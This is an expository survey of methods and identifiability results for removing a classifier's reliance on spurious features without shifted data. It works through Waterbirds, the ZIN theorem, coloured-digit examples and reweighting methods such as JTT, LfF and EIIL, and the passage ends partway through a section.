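# What assumptions let spurious-feature repair work without shifted data

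## Intended features, spurious features and shifted data

Spurious correlation is a standard problem in machine learning. Training adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples as often as possible. If two properties of the inputs both predict the label, the trained model may rely on either, even if its designers wanted only one. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe a network that Zech and colleagues trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The network had learned to recognize a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token's position predicted the disease because technicians at different hospitals placed it slightly differently and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

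Most methods for repairing such a model use extra data in which the two properties don't always occur together. Without such data, a method has to rely on an assumption, and its success depends on whether that assumption holds.

### The Waterbirds images

A common test case is Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted each onto a background from another: ocean or lake for "water", bamboo or broadleaf forest for "land". The label is the type of bird. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, everything else as landbirds. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds sit on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the background predicts the label almost as well as the bird does. Crossing bird with background gives four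 groups, whose sizes *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

An annotation that gives the background of an image, so that anyone can sort the images into these four groups, is a group label.

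A classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%, and wrong on every image in the two small groups. Average accuracy hides this. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over all pairs (y, a) of P(model is correct | label y, background a)

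The background-only classifier has a worst-group accuracy of zero. A ResNet-50 (a standard image network) trained in the ordinary way, by minimising average loss on the training data, had an average test accuracy of 97.3% but only 60.0% on its worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 of waterbirds on land, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem.

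Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a test that changed the mix of species inside a minority group of Waterbirds. Most of the methods compared lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy, although the definitions of the four groups stayed the same.

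### What "spurious" can mean

In Waterbirds, the bird is the intended feature, the one the designers want the model to use. Papers also call this the core, causal or invariant feature. The background is the spurious feature, or shortcut. Which feature is intended depends on the task, not on the pixels. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) also reports similar results on a reversed task, in which the background is the label and the bird is the spurious feature.

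Researchers call a feature "spurious" in at least three senses. The first is that its link with the label varies between environments. An environment is a part of the data, such as one hospital or one website, within which the link has a single fixed strength. The second is that the feature has no causal bearing on the label, so changing only the feature would leave the correct label unchanged. The third is that the designers do not want the model to use it. Statisticians use the causal sense, but machine-learning researchers mostly do not. Bell and Wang found a causal definition in only 12 of 287 papers. The most common ground for calling a correlation spurious was generalisation beyond the training data (44% of papers), followed by relevance to the task (36%), harm (28%) and what a human would use (18%).

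A toy model in *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows how these senses differ. A classifier reads restaurant-review sentences like "The pizza was not greasy" and predicts whether the reviewer's verdict is positive. Each sentence has a dish, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. The verdict depends only on the verb and the adjective.

The word "pizza" is spurious in every sense if reviewers merely happen to like pizza and dislike sushi. In Eisenstein's model, a number α between −1 and 1 sets the strength of that preference. Half the reviews concern pizza, and a share (1 + α)/2 of those are positive. At α = 0.8, the word "pizza" predicts a positive verdict 90% of the time. Reviewers in another town could have the opposite preference, which would reverse the sign of α. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would leave "not greasy" a compliment, and no designer wants a sentiment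 model to rely on the dish.

The word "not" is harder to classify. Suppose 90% of positive reviews are plain ("was delicious") and 10% negate a bad quality ("was not greasy"), while 60% of negative reviews are plain ("was greasy") and 40% negate a good quality ("was not delicious"). If positive and negative reviews are equally common, a review that contains a negation is negative in 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4) = 80% of cases. This link is unstable because it depends on writing habits. If half the reviews of each kind used a negation, the figure would fall to 50%. The link is also causal, since deleting "not" reverses the verdict. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, call such a feature necessary but not sufficient, because the correct label depends on it but also on other features. They contrast it with irrelevant features, such as the director's name in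 a film review. Designers want a model that uses the word "not" without predicting "negative" whenever it appears.

With the same numbers, a review that uses an adjective for a bad quality, such as "greasy", is negative in 0.6/(0.1 + 0.6) = 86% of cases. This figure too falls to 50% if half the reviews of each kind use a negation, and changing the adjective also flips the verdict. "Greasy" and "not" therefore don't differ in stability or causation, yet researchers worry about models that rely on negation and not about models that rely on adjectives. Eisenstein tests whether a word alone carries information about the label and whether changing the word changes the label. He concludes that neither test can single out the negation, and that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain.

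A non-causal link can also be acceptable to use. In Bell and Wang's example, the brightness of the night predicts the tidal range because the moon drives both. The link is stable, so a tide forecaster could make good use of it.

A spurious feature, under the definition that fits all these cases, is a property of the input that predicts the label in training but that the designers do not want the model to use. Instability and causal irrelevance are evidence, often good, of what designers will want, but treating them as the definition can lead a repair to remove information the model needs. Joshi and colleagues took a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and erased two features that the literature counts as spurious from its internal representations. One was exclamation marks that they had planted in the data, and the other was the overlap in words between the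 two sentences. Erasing the exclamation marks hardly affected accuracy, but erasing the overlap sharply reduced accuracy on the examples where overlap misleads, because the model needs information about which words the sentences share before it can work out how they relate.

### Distinguishing examples, and data without any

A distinguishing example is an input whose intended and spurious features indicate different labels, such as a gull in a forest or a woodpecker over a lake. The Waterbirds training set has 240 of them, 5% of the total. Shifted data are a sample in which distinguishing examples are more common than in the training data. The Waterbirds validation set, which researchers use to choose a method's settings, is shifted data because 599 of its 1,199 images are distinguishing examples. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it to measure performance on the small groups accurately, and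 they warn that in a typical application the validation set would come from a random split of the available data.

Waterbirds as published is a case of partial correlation, in which the training data contain a minority of distinguishing examples, usually unmarked. Under complete correlation, the training data contain none. This difference is easy to miss because descriptions of methods tend to focus on the annotations a method needs, and a method that needs no group labels may still need distinguishing examples in its training set. Just Train Twice (JTT), for example, trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, in the hope that many of them are distinguishing examples. If the training set has no distinguishing examples, the extra weight goes to other examples.

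In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) deleted both small groups from the Waterbirds training set and measured worst-group accuracy over all four groups. Ordinary training scored 7.0%, JTT 26.5%, and group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of minimising the loss on the worst group, 47.1%. All three scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing. Lee and colleagues' own method, DivDis, reached 82.4%, but it also used the unlabelled images of the balanced validation set and correct labels for 16 of them, which the other methods did not get.

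Kirichenko and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation under ordinary training. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% with balanced backgrounds, 73.8% at the usual 95%, and 38.4% at complete correlation. That last figure and the 7.0% from Lee and colleagues describe nominally the same situation. The two teams prepared their data and trained their networks separately, so the gap could have several causes, but a gap of that size is unsurprising where the data leave the choice of feature open and the details of training settle it. (Both papers print the sizes of the Waterbirds groups against the wrong groups. Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group, with 56 images, is waterbirds on land.)

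### What a method may know

Repair methods differ in the help they take for granted. From most to least:

- **Distinguishing examples with correct labels and group labels.** Group DRO uses group labels for the whole training set. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022) assumes them only for a small set beside a large one that lacks them.
- **Distinguishing examples with correct labels only.** JTT trains on data of this kind.
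- **Inputs without labels.** DivDis trains several classifiers that agree on the training data and disagree on unlabelled images, and then needs a little more information to choose between them.
- **Environment labels.** These record which source each training example came from. Invariant risk minimisation, which Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, uses them to look for features that predict the label consistently across environments.
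- **None.** The method has the training inputs and their labels.

Methods further down this list can still depend on distinguishing examples, because unlabelled inputs help only if they include some. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) describes a test on celebrity portraits in which the unlabelled pictures had the same complete skew between hair colour and gender as the labelled ones, with no blond men and no women of other hair colours. Models trained on the labelled pictures guessed the missing labels almost perfectly, so the unlabelled pictures contained nothing to contradict the spurious feature. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports that DivDis and similar methods had increasing difficulty using the intended feature as the unlabelled images went from balanced to completely correlated.

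Environment labels likewise cannot help separate the two features if the background agrees with the bird in every example. If the rate of agreement differs between two environments, at least one has a rate below 100% and so contains examples that distinguish the features.

Methods can also get help during tuning, when researchers choose settings such as the learning rate or the length of training. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) separates methods with no group labels from methods that have them in a validation set for tuning. Those validation labels help a lot. In figures that Lee and colleagues reproduce, JTT's worst-group accuracy on the original Waterbirds is 86.7% when researchers choose its settings by worst-group accuracy and 62.5% when they choose by average accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that the earlier group-robustness methods they review,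 including those that infer the groups, all tune on a validation set in which minority groups are well represented.

In the strict sense, "without shifted data" means that a method cannot train or tune on any additional sample richer in distinguishing examples than the training set, whether that sample has group labels, correct labels or no labels. The method can still use the training set (including any distinguishing examples it happens to contain), annotations of that set (such as environment labels), and existing knowledge of the task. A method that needs a small balanced sample relaxes this condition, so it matters how small the sample can be.

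### Find, decide, change

Repairing a model means finding which features it uses, deciding which of them are unwanted, and changing the model so that it stops using those. Each step is harder without shifted data. When the intended and spurious features give the same answer on every available input, the model's answers don't show which feature it relies on. But a researcher can edit the inputs or look inside the model, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few directions that people can often interpret. The researcher can also change the model without new examples, for instance by ablation, which sets an internal feature to zero or to its average.

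Choosing between features requires knowing which one is intended. Lee and colleagues paired handwritten digits with photographs of cars and trucks, so that digit and vehicle were perfectly correlated in training. Their method, again using unlabelled shifted images, produced a network with two outputs that agreed on the training pairs. A heat map over a single training pair showed that one output relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. They could pick the right output from that one pair because they already knew that the vehicle was the intended feature. If the task had been to read digits, the same heat map would have led them to choose the other output.

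The survey by Ye and colleagues calls one family of methods "identification then mitigation", a name that includes no separate step for deciding which feature is unwanted. These methods typically use a first network to pick out the difficult examples, then favour those examples when training a second. This amounts to deciding in advance that whatever the first network learned is the unwanted feature. Some such rule is hard to avoid, because finding and changing features concern the model, which can be inspected, while the decision concerns what the designers intended. When the intended and spurious features are completely correlated, the training labels fit both equally well.

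## Why training data alone cannot say which feature is spurious

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that inputs and labels alone are never enough to work out which feature is spurious, even when the training data contain some distinguishing examples. They consider data pooled from several environments, with no record of which environment each example came from. They treat the direct causes of the label as the invariant features, because the link between a label and its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change. In their examples, the invariant feature is also the intended one.

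### One table, two stories

Their smallest example has two binary features, X1 and X2, and a binary label Y. It helps to picture images of the digits 0 and 1 in red or green ink, where X1 is the shape of the digit and X2 its colour. Half the labels are 0 and half are 1. Each feature matches the label in most examples:

| Shape (X1) matches label | Colour (X2) matches label | Share of examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
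| Yes | Yes | 0.6375 |
| Yes | No | 0.1125 |
| No | Yes | 0.2125 |
| No | No | 0.0375 |

Shape matches the label in 0.6375 + 0.1125 = 75% of examples, and colour in 0.6375 + 0.2125 = 85%. The two features disagree in 32.5% of examples. The correlation is therefore partial, and far more examples distinguish the two features than the 5% in Waterbirds.

In one story that produces this table, shape is the intended feature. A fair coin decides the shape. The label equals the shape with probability 0.75 and is the opposite otherwise. The colour then depends on the label. It equals the label with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2. Each environment supplies half the data, so colour matches the label 85% of the time overall. Once the label is fixed, shape and colour are independent, and each entry in the table is a product:

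- both match: 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375
- only shape matches: 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125
- only colour matches: 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125
- neither matches: 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375

In the other story, colour is the intended feature. A fair coin decides the colour, and the label equals the colour with probability 0.85. The shape then depends on the label, matching it with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2, an average of 0.75. Multiplying these probabilities gives the same four numbers as in the first story.

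A learner that receives only the pooled examples gets the same data under both stories. Apart from randomness in training, it will therefore learn the same function, which will be wrong in the shape story if it relies on colour and in the colour story if it relies on shape. More data would only make the estimates of the four numbers more precise.

### The theorem

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises the example. Take any distribution P(X, Y) pooled from several environments, with invariant features Xv and spurious features Xs. The only condition is that P(Xs, Y) is not zero. Then there are alternative invariant features X′v and spurious features X′s such that:

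- X′v differs from Xv and includes at least some of the features in Xs;
- X′v and X′s, together with some random noise, generate the same P(X, Y).

The proof rests on the fact that one can generate three random variables in any order without changing their joint distribution. Draw one from its own distribution, draw another from its distribution given the one already drawn, and draw the last given both. In symbols,

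P(Xs) · P(Y | Xs) · P(Xv | Y, Xs) = P(Xv, Xs, Y).

Lin and colleagues start with the spurious feature and treat it as the cause of the label. They draw the label from P(Y | Xs), then draw the formerly invariant feature. If the invariant features have several components, they swap only one of them with the spurious features.

The digit table illustrates the recipe, starting with colour. The label equals the colour in 85% of cases. Shape matches the label in 0.6375/0.85 = 75% of those cases and in 0.1125/0.15 = 75% of the rest. These are the rates in the colour story, even though the shape story produced the table. The proof reproduces only the pooled distribution, but one can add environments by letting the last step vary around its average, as the rate at which shape matches the label varies between 80% and 70%.

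Similar impossibility results exist for causal discovery, separating mixed signals, and inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Like the theorem here, they rule out only methods that add no assumptions. A method that adds an assumption succeeds where that assumption is true.

### Coloured digits and their mirror image

Lin and colleagues tested the consequences on real images. In Coloured MNIST (CMNIST), a common benchmark of handwritten digits in two colours, shape is the intended feature and colour is spurious. They built a second dataset, MCOLOR, which reverses these roles but keeps the same joint distribution of shape, colour and label in the pooled training data. In both test sets, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. A classifier that used only shape would therefore score about 75% on CMNIST and 10% on MCOLOR, while one that used only colour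 would score about 10% on CMNIST and 85% on MCOLOR.

They compared ordinary training with two methods that don't use environment labels: EIIL, which infers environments from a first network's errors, and LfF, which, like JTT, gives more weight to the examples a first network gets wrong. They also ran invariant risk minimisation (IRM) with the true environment labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

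| Method | Knows the environments | CMNIST (shape intended) | MCOLOR (colour intended) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Ordinary training on the intended feature only | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL relied mostly on shape in both datasets and LfF mostly on colour, although the correct feature was shape in CMNIST and colour in MCOLOR. On CMNIST, EIIL did as well as IRM without being given the environments, so a researcher who tested only on that dataset could easily conclude that environment labels are unnecessary. One who tested only on MCOLOR could conclude that LfF is the better method. A score on a single benchmark partly measures how well a method's built-in preference suits that benchmark.

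Training accuracy was nearly the same on CMNIST and MCOLOR for the methods without environment labels, so it did not indicate which feature was spurious. It went from 72.5% on CMNIST to 74.0% on MCOLOR for EIIL, from 76.7% to 76.6% for LfF and from 86.4% to 86.3% for ordinary training. For IRM it rose from 71.4% to 84.9%, because IRM also had the environment labels, which differ between the datasets.

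The table of four numbers also shows why EIIL might choose shape. The environments it infers depend on what its first network happened to learn. Suppose that network relies on colour, and the pooled examples are sorted into those it gets right (85%) and those it gets wrong (15%). Colour matches the label in every example of the first group and in none of the second, so colour appears unstable. Shape matches the label in 75% of each group, so shape appears invariant. If the first network had relied on shape, the same sorting would have made shape appear unstable and colour appear invariant, since colour would match the label in 85% of each group.

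Lin and colleagues prove a corollary that training data alone cannot show which feature is spurious. Their method, ZIN, works only if the intended feature keeps the same link with the label however the method groups the examples. Groups computed from the inputs and labels break this condition, because some grouping will always make the intended feature look unstable too.

ZIN instead forms its groups from auxiliary information recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. The link between the intended feature and the label must not vary with this information, but for each spurious feature, some grouping must change its link with the label. Lin and colleagues trained models to detect smiles in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, with gender as the spurious feature. In the worst test environment, ordinary training scored 47.6%, as did ZIN with one extra annotation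 of each face. ZIN scored 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which had the gender labels, scored 75.0%.

Choosing the auxiliary information requires knowledge of the task, because anything that directly causes the label or results from it is unsuitable. When ZIN was used to classify land cover from satellite data, with Africa held out for testing, it reached 66.1% with location as the auxiliary information and 62.5% with climate variables. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that climate carries information about land cover itself.

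### Equal strengths and complete correlation

In the digit example, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so the rule "the stronger predictor is spurious" would reject colour. That is right for CMNIST and wrong for MCOLOR. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which such a rule gives no answer. It considers graphs, such as molecules drawn as networks of atoms, in which one part is the intended feature and another is merely correlated with the label. The intended part mismatches the label 20% of the time in both environments. The spurious part mismatches it 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. In the pooled data, both parts mismatch the label 20% of the time, and swapping their roles leaves the data unchanged.

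Even there the two parts disagree in 32% of the graphs (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2), and the label matches each part in half of those. Under complete correlation, there are no such examples. In the digit table, the two middle rows would drop to zero, and shape and colour would match the label in exactly the same examples. Their correlations with the label would then be equally strong, so comparing how the two features relate to the label could not distinguish them. They could be distinguished only by their own properties, such as how large, simple or easy to learn each one is.

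In Chen and colleagues' example, knowing the environments makes it possible to identify the spurious part, because only that part's error rate changes between them. This does not help under complete correlation, where the two parts' error rates are always equal.

Lin and colleagues note a related difficulty when the intended feature predicts the label perfectly. A model that uses both the intended and the spurious feature can then also predict perfectly in every environment, so it passes a test for stability. They expect this case to be rare because labels usually contain some noise. However, the Waterbirds dataset comes close to it because the type of bird defines the label.

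### What known environments add

For the digits, the match rates within each environment differ between the two stories:

| | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape story, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Shape story, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Colour story, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Colour story, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either story, pooled | 75% | 85% |

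When the environments are known, the intended feature is the one whose rate stays constant across them, which is the pattern IRM is designed to find. This still requires an assumption, but the assumption is now that the intended feature is stable and every spurious feature varies.

How much the environments help depends on how different they are. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this with a separation parameter γ. Hold the intended features V at some value v. For each spurious feature Sj, compute its average in every environment e and take the gap between the highest and the lowest:

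Δj(v) = max over e of E[Sj | V = v, e] − min over e of E[Sj | V = v, e]

Then take the largest gap over all the spurious features, square it, average over the values of V, and take the square root:

γ = √( E[ max over j of Δj(V)² ] )

In the shape story, a digit with X1 = 1 has colour X2 = 1 with probability 0.65 in environment 1 and 0.70 in environment 2. The gap is 0.05 for both X1 = 1 and X1 = 0, so γ = 0.05. In the colour story, the corresponding probabilities are 0.71 and 0.64, so γ = 0.07.

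If colour matched the label 85% of the time in both environments of the shape story, γ would be zero. Each environment would then have the same four-number table as the pooled data. The colour story could reproduce both tables, so the environment labels would not help distinguish the two stories. Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model in which the spurious features equal the label times a factor set by the environment, plus noise. If the factor is the same in all environments, the intended features are not identifiable at any sample size.

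A positive γ is not sufficient either. Because γ uses the largest gap, a single varying feature makes it positive even if other spurious features never vary. Suppose hospitals differ in where technicians place the metal token on an X-ray patient, but all of them use a portable scanner for the sickest patients. Comparing hospitals would reveal that the token is spurious, but not that the scanner is. Zhou and colleagues therefore also require every spurious direction to vary across environments. Their general condition requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, although fewer can suffice when the spurious variation has more structure.

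Where that requirement holds, their linear model gives a threshold for the number of examples needed per environment:

n* ∝ k(d − k) / (m γ²)

Here d is the number of dimensions, k is the number of intended dimensions, and m is the number of environments. Halving γ quadruples the data required, so a few very different environments can help more than many similar ones. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues' procedure correctly selected 20% of the intended features when γ was 0.1 and 100% when γ was 0.6.

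Their evidence from photographs is weaker. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% with "low diversity" to 86% with "high diversity". But they created the high-diversity setting by removing a bias that the environments shared. Ordinary training gained even more, from 68% to 84%. A weaker spurious correlation would explain both gains, even if diversity between environments had no effect.

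### Identifiable but hard to find

Even when the environments are different enough to single out the intended feature, finding it may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct cases with many input variables, where the label depends on one hidden combination of a few of them. They add a spurious variable whose link with the label changes between environments. Data from two environments are enough for an exhaustive search to find the hidden combination. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the search takes exponential time. Any algorithm that found the combination in polynomial time would solve a sparse-recovery problem that Zhou and colleagues assume to be hard.

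The result depends on that assumption. Zhou and colleagues motivate it with the well-known conjecture that finding a planted clique (a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network) is hard, but they do not claim that the conjecture implies it. The result also concerns the worst case, and they list conditions under which fast methods work, for instance when the spurious features' correlation with the label visibly changes between environments. They place Waterbirds, CelebA and CMNIST roughly in this class.

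On simulated data with 20 features, 4 of them intended, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy. The search was feasible because there are only 4,845 ways to choose 4 features out of 20. Zhou and colleagues designed the simulations to contain many near-invariant decoys and did not implement the construction in the proof. The simulations show that the tradeoff between computation and data can occur, but not that it limits repairs of real networks.

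More computation helps when a feature is identifiable but hard to find, but not when the data leave two features symmetric, as in Lin and colleagues' theorem.

### The objection that real data are not symmetric

One objection is that the theorem describes a worst case. Learning methods don't have to treat shape and colour as interchangeable, and real spurious features tend to differ recognisably from intended ones.

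The theorem supplies a rival story for every distribution it covers, though many of these stories are absurd. For the pneumonia detector, the rival story is that the position of the metal token determines whether a patient has pneumonia, and that the appearance of the lungs follows from that. Any doctor would reject it, but would do so using knowledge of tokens and lungs that the images and labels do not contain. The objection is right that people can often choose between the stories, and this does not contradict the theorem, which concerns only what inputs and labels determine.

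Chen and colleagues try to state the missing asymmetry in general terms, using two assumptions for learning from pooled graphs. "Variation sufficiency" requires that each spurious part's link with the label differ between at least two environments. "Variation consistency", as they explain it, requires that the same part have the stronger link with the label in every environment. They consider the second assumption realistic because the way chemists collect molecules is unlikely to change whether, say, an –OH group or the molecule's scaffold is more strongly linked with the label.

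Pooled data cannot confirm that consistency holds. In the shape example, colour is the stronger predictor in both environments, at 80% and 90% against 75% for shape. If the rates for colour were 70% and 100% instead, the average would still be 85% and the pooled table would be identical, but shape would be the stronger predictor in environment 1. The assumption therefore has to come from knowledge of how the data were collected.

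Chen and colleagues write that consistency resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but the arithmetic shows that it does not. In both the shape story and the colour story, colour is the stronger predictor in both environments, so both stories satisfy both assumptions and still produce the same table. Someone must also know whether the stronger feature is the intended or the spurious one, which Chen and colleagues say is usually unknown without environment information. The guarantee for their method, GALA, also depends on a premise about how an auxiliary model divides the graphs, and at least one of the two stories must violate that premise.

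The GALA experiments do not contradict this, because the two datasets they compare have different pooled distributions. Both datasets have three classes of graph. When the intended part had strength 0.8 and the spurious part 0.6, GALA scored 84.3% and ordinary training scored 77.3%. When the strengths were 0.7 and 0.9, the scores were 72.5% and 42.7%. A counterpart to MCOLOR would keep the pooled graphs the same and swap which part is intended. GALA would have to fail on at least one dataset in such a pair.

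On real data the asymmetry can run in either direction, and the training data in two tests by Lin and colleagues gave no sign of which to expect. In their land-cover test, EIIL raised accuracy on the held-out continent from 58.3% to 64.8%. They suspect that its first network had learned the spurious features, as the method requires. In their house-price test, where models trained on houses built up to 1950 predicted the prices of newer ones, EIIL roughly doubled the error in the worst test period, from 0.67 to 1.39.

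Engineers often separate core from spurious features by hand. In *FiLoRA*, Chung, Han and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a written instruction increase or reduce a model's use of different kinds of evidence, such as a film's plot or the colours of its poster. They sorted the kinds of evidence into "core" and "spurious" in advance, using a taxonomy rather than the data. Under neutral instructions, the model's predictions were almost equally sensitive to the two groups (0.112 for core, 0.098 for spurious), which shows that a model's use of evidence may barely distinguish them. An instruction to focus on core evidence changed the figures to 0.184 and 0.071. Sensitivity here means how much the output changes when one adjusts the model's use of a group, so these results do not test whether association with the label could separate core from spurious evidence.

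If a method exploits an asymmetry in real data, it assumes that the asymmetry exists, and Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state that assumption. They say that EIIL, LfF and JTT assume the first network relies heavily or entirely on the spurious feature. This holds on CMNIST, where an ordinarily trained network relies on colour and colour is spurious. An ordinarily trained network also relies on colour on MCOLOR, but the assumption fails there because colour is the feature that the designers want it to use.

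## Assuming the spurious feature is learned first

Just Train Twice (JTT), Learning from Failure (LfF) and EIIL each train one network in order to use its mistakes. All three assume that a model's predictions follow the spurious feature early in training, or when the model is deliberately kept weak, so the examples it gets wrong are the ones that distinguish the spurious feature from the intended one.

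The assumption is that the network learns the spurious feature before the intended one, and that little else causes errors at that stage. Neither claim describes the function the network computes at the end of training. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds network finished training with no training errors to collect, but still did badly on its worst group. A network could also learn the background first and rely mostly on the bird later.

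### Evidence for an order of learning

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images with two properties that went together in 99% of the training set, and swapped which property was the label. With coloured digits, a network trained to read the digit scored 50.3% on a balanced test set, against 96.4% for a network trained on balanced data. When the task was to name the colour, the scores were 99.97% and 100%. With small photographs that had different types of image corruption, the skewed training set also greatly reduced accuracy at recognising the object but hardly affected accuracy at recognising the corruption.

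When the spurious feature was easier to learn, the training loss on examples that fit the correlation fell quickly to zero, while the loss on examples that broke it rose at first and fell only later. When the intended feature was easier, the two losses were almost the same throughout training. Nam and colleagues conclude that a correlation is harmful only if the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one, in which case the network learns the spurious feature first.

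### Just Train Twice, step by step

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turn this into a short procedure:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop after T steps.
2. Collect the error set E, which contains every training example the network misclassifies.
3. Copy each example in E until it appears λ times. Keep one copy of everything else.
4. Train a new network on the enlarged set in the ordinary way.

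The new network therefore minimises

λ · (sum of losses over E) + (sum of losses over all other examples).

The stopping time matters because a network that trains too long fits every training example and leaves E empty. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs (passes through the data) and lower with fewer or more epochs.

The digit table from Lin and colleagues' example shows what the reweighting does. Suppose the first network follows colour exactly. It is wrong in the two rows where colour does not match the label, which make up 0.1125 + 0.0375 = 15% of the data. Setting λ = 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.67 gives the errors as much total weight as everything else:

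| Shape matches label | Colour matches label | Original share | Weight | New share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 0.6375 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Yes | No | 0.1125 | 5.67 | 0.375 |
| No | Yes | 0.2125 | 1 | 0.125 |
| No | No | 0.0375 | 5.67 | 0.125 |

Colour now matches the label in 50% of the data and is useless, while shape still matches in 75%. Training a second network on this data therefore favours shape.

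The procedure removes whichever feature the first network learned. If colour were the intended feature, the calculation would be the same, and the reweighting would remove colour and leave the second network with the spurious feature. If the first network learns shape instead, its errors have mass 0.25, so giving them a weight of 3 reduces shape to chance accuracy, while colour stays at 85%.

Too large a weight also does damage. With weight λ, colour matches the label in a fraction 0.85/(0.85 + 0.15λ) of the reweighted data. At λ = 17 the fraction is 25%, so the opposite of the colour predicts the label as well as shape does, and above 17 it predicts better.

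The error set has to come from a model that still relies on the spurious feature. Liu and colleagues tried recomputing the set during the second round of training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% when they updated it every 50 epochs, but 72.1% with updates every 20 epochs and 77.1% with updates every 10. They don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that the second network starts making other kinds of errors as it stops using the background.

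### Relative losses, inferred environments and early clusters

LfF replaces the yes-or-no error set with a continuous weight and trains both networks at once. Its first network uses a loss that multiplies the usual gradient for each example by p^q, where p is the probability the network already gives the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. With q = 0.7, an example at p = 0.95 keeps 96% of its gradient and one at p = 0.05 keeps 12%. The network thus concentrates on what it already finds easy, which is meant to keep it dependent on the spurious feature. The second network weights each example by

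W = (first network's loss) / (first network's loss + second network's loss).

Suppose the second network gives the correct label a probability of 0.6. W is then 0.09 if the first network gives that label 0.95, and 0.85 if the first network gives it 0.05.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL; Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) splits the training set into two environments so that the link between the first network's predictions and the labels varies as much as possible between them. It then gives these environments to a method that needs environments or groups, such as IRM or group DRO. Creager and colleagues prove that if the first network uses only the spurious feature, such a split separates the examples where that feature agrees with the label from those where it disagrees. With two classes, the disagreeing examples are the same as JTT's error set. With group DRO as the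 second stage, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. EIIL worked better when the first network had not finished training, which Creager and colleagues attribute to the background being learned early.

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPARE, which uses information from even earlier in training. SPARE clusters the training examples by the network's outputs in the first few epochs, then samples each cluster in inverse proportion to its size. If the clusters in the digit example matched the 85% and 15% groups, this would give the same 5.67-fold ratio without a search for λ. Yang and colleagues argue that methods based on errors miss many minority examples, and then have to upweight the few they find so heavily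 that they amplify weaker spurious correlations among those examples.

### A condition for learning the spurious feature faster

Liu and colleagues listed it as an open question why briefly trained networks latch onto spurious features so consistently. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition under which this happens in a simplified model:

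β^s(2α − 1) > β^c

Each label is either +1 or −1, and so is the spurious attribute. α is the share of training examples in which the two agree, so 2α − 1 is the share that agree minus the share that disagree. β^s and β^c are the strengths of the spurious feature and the intended ("core") feature. In the model, a feature's strength is how far a training step on one example moves the output on other examples through that feature.

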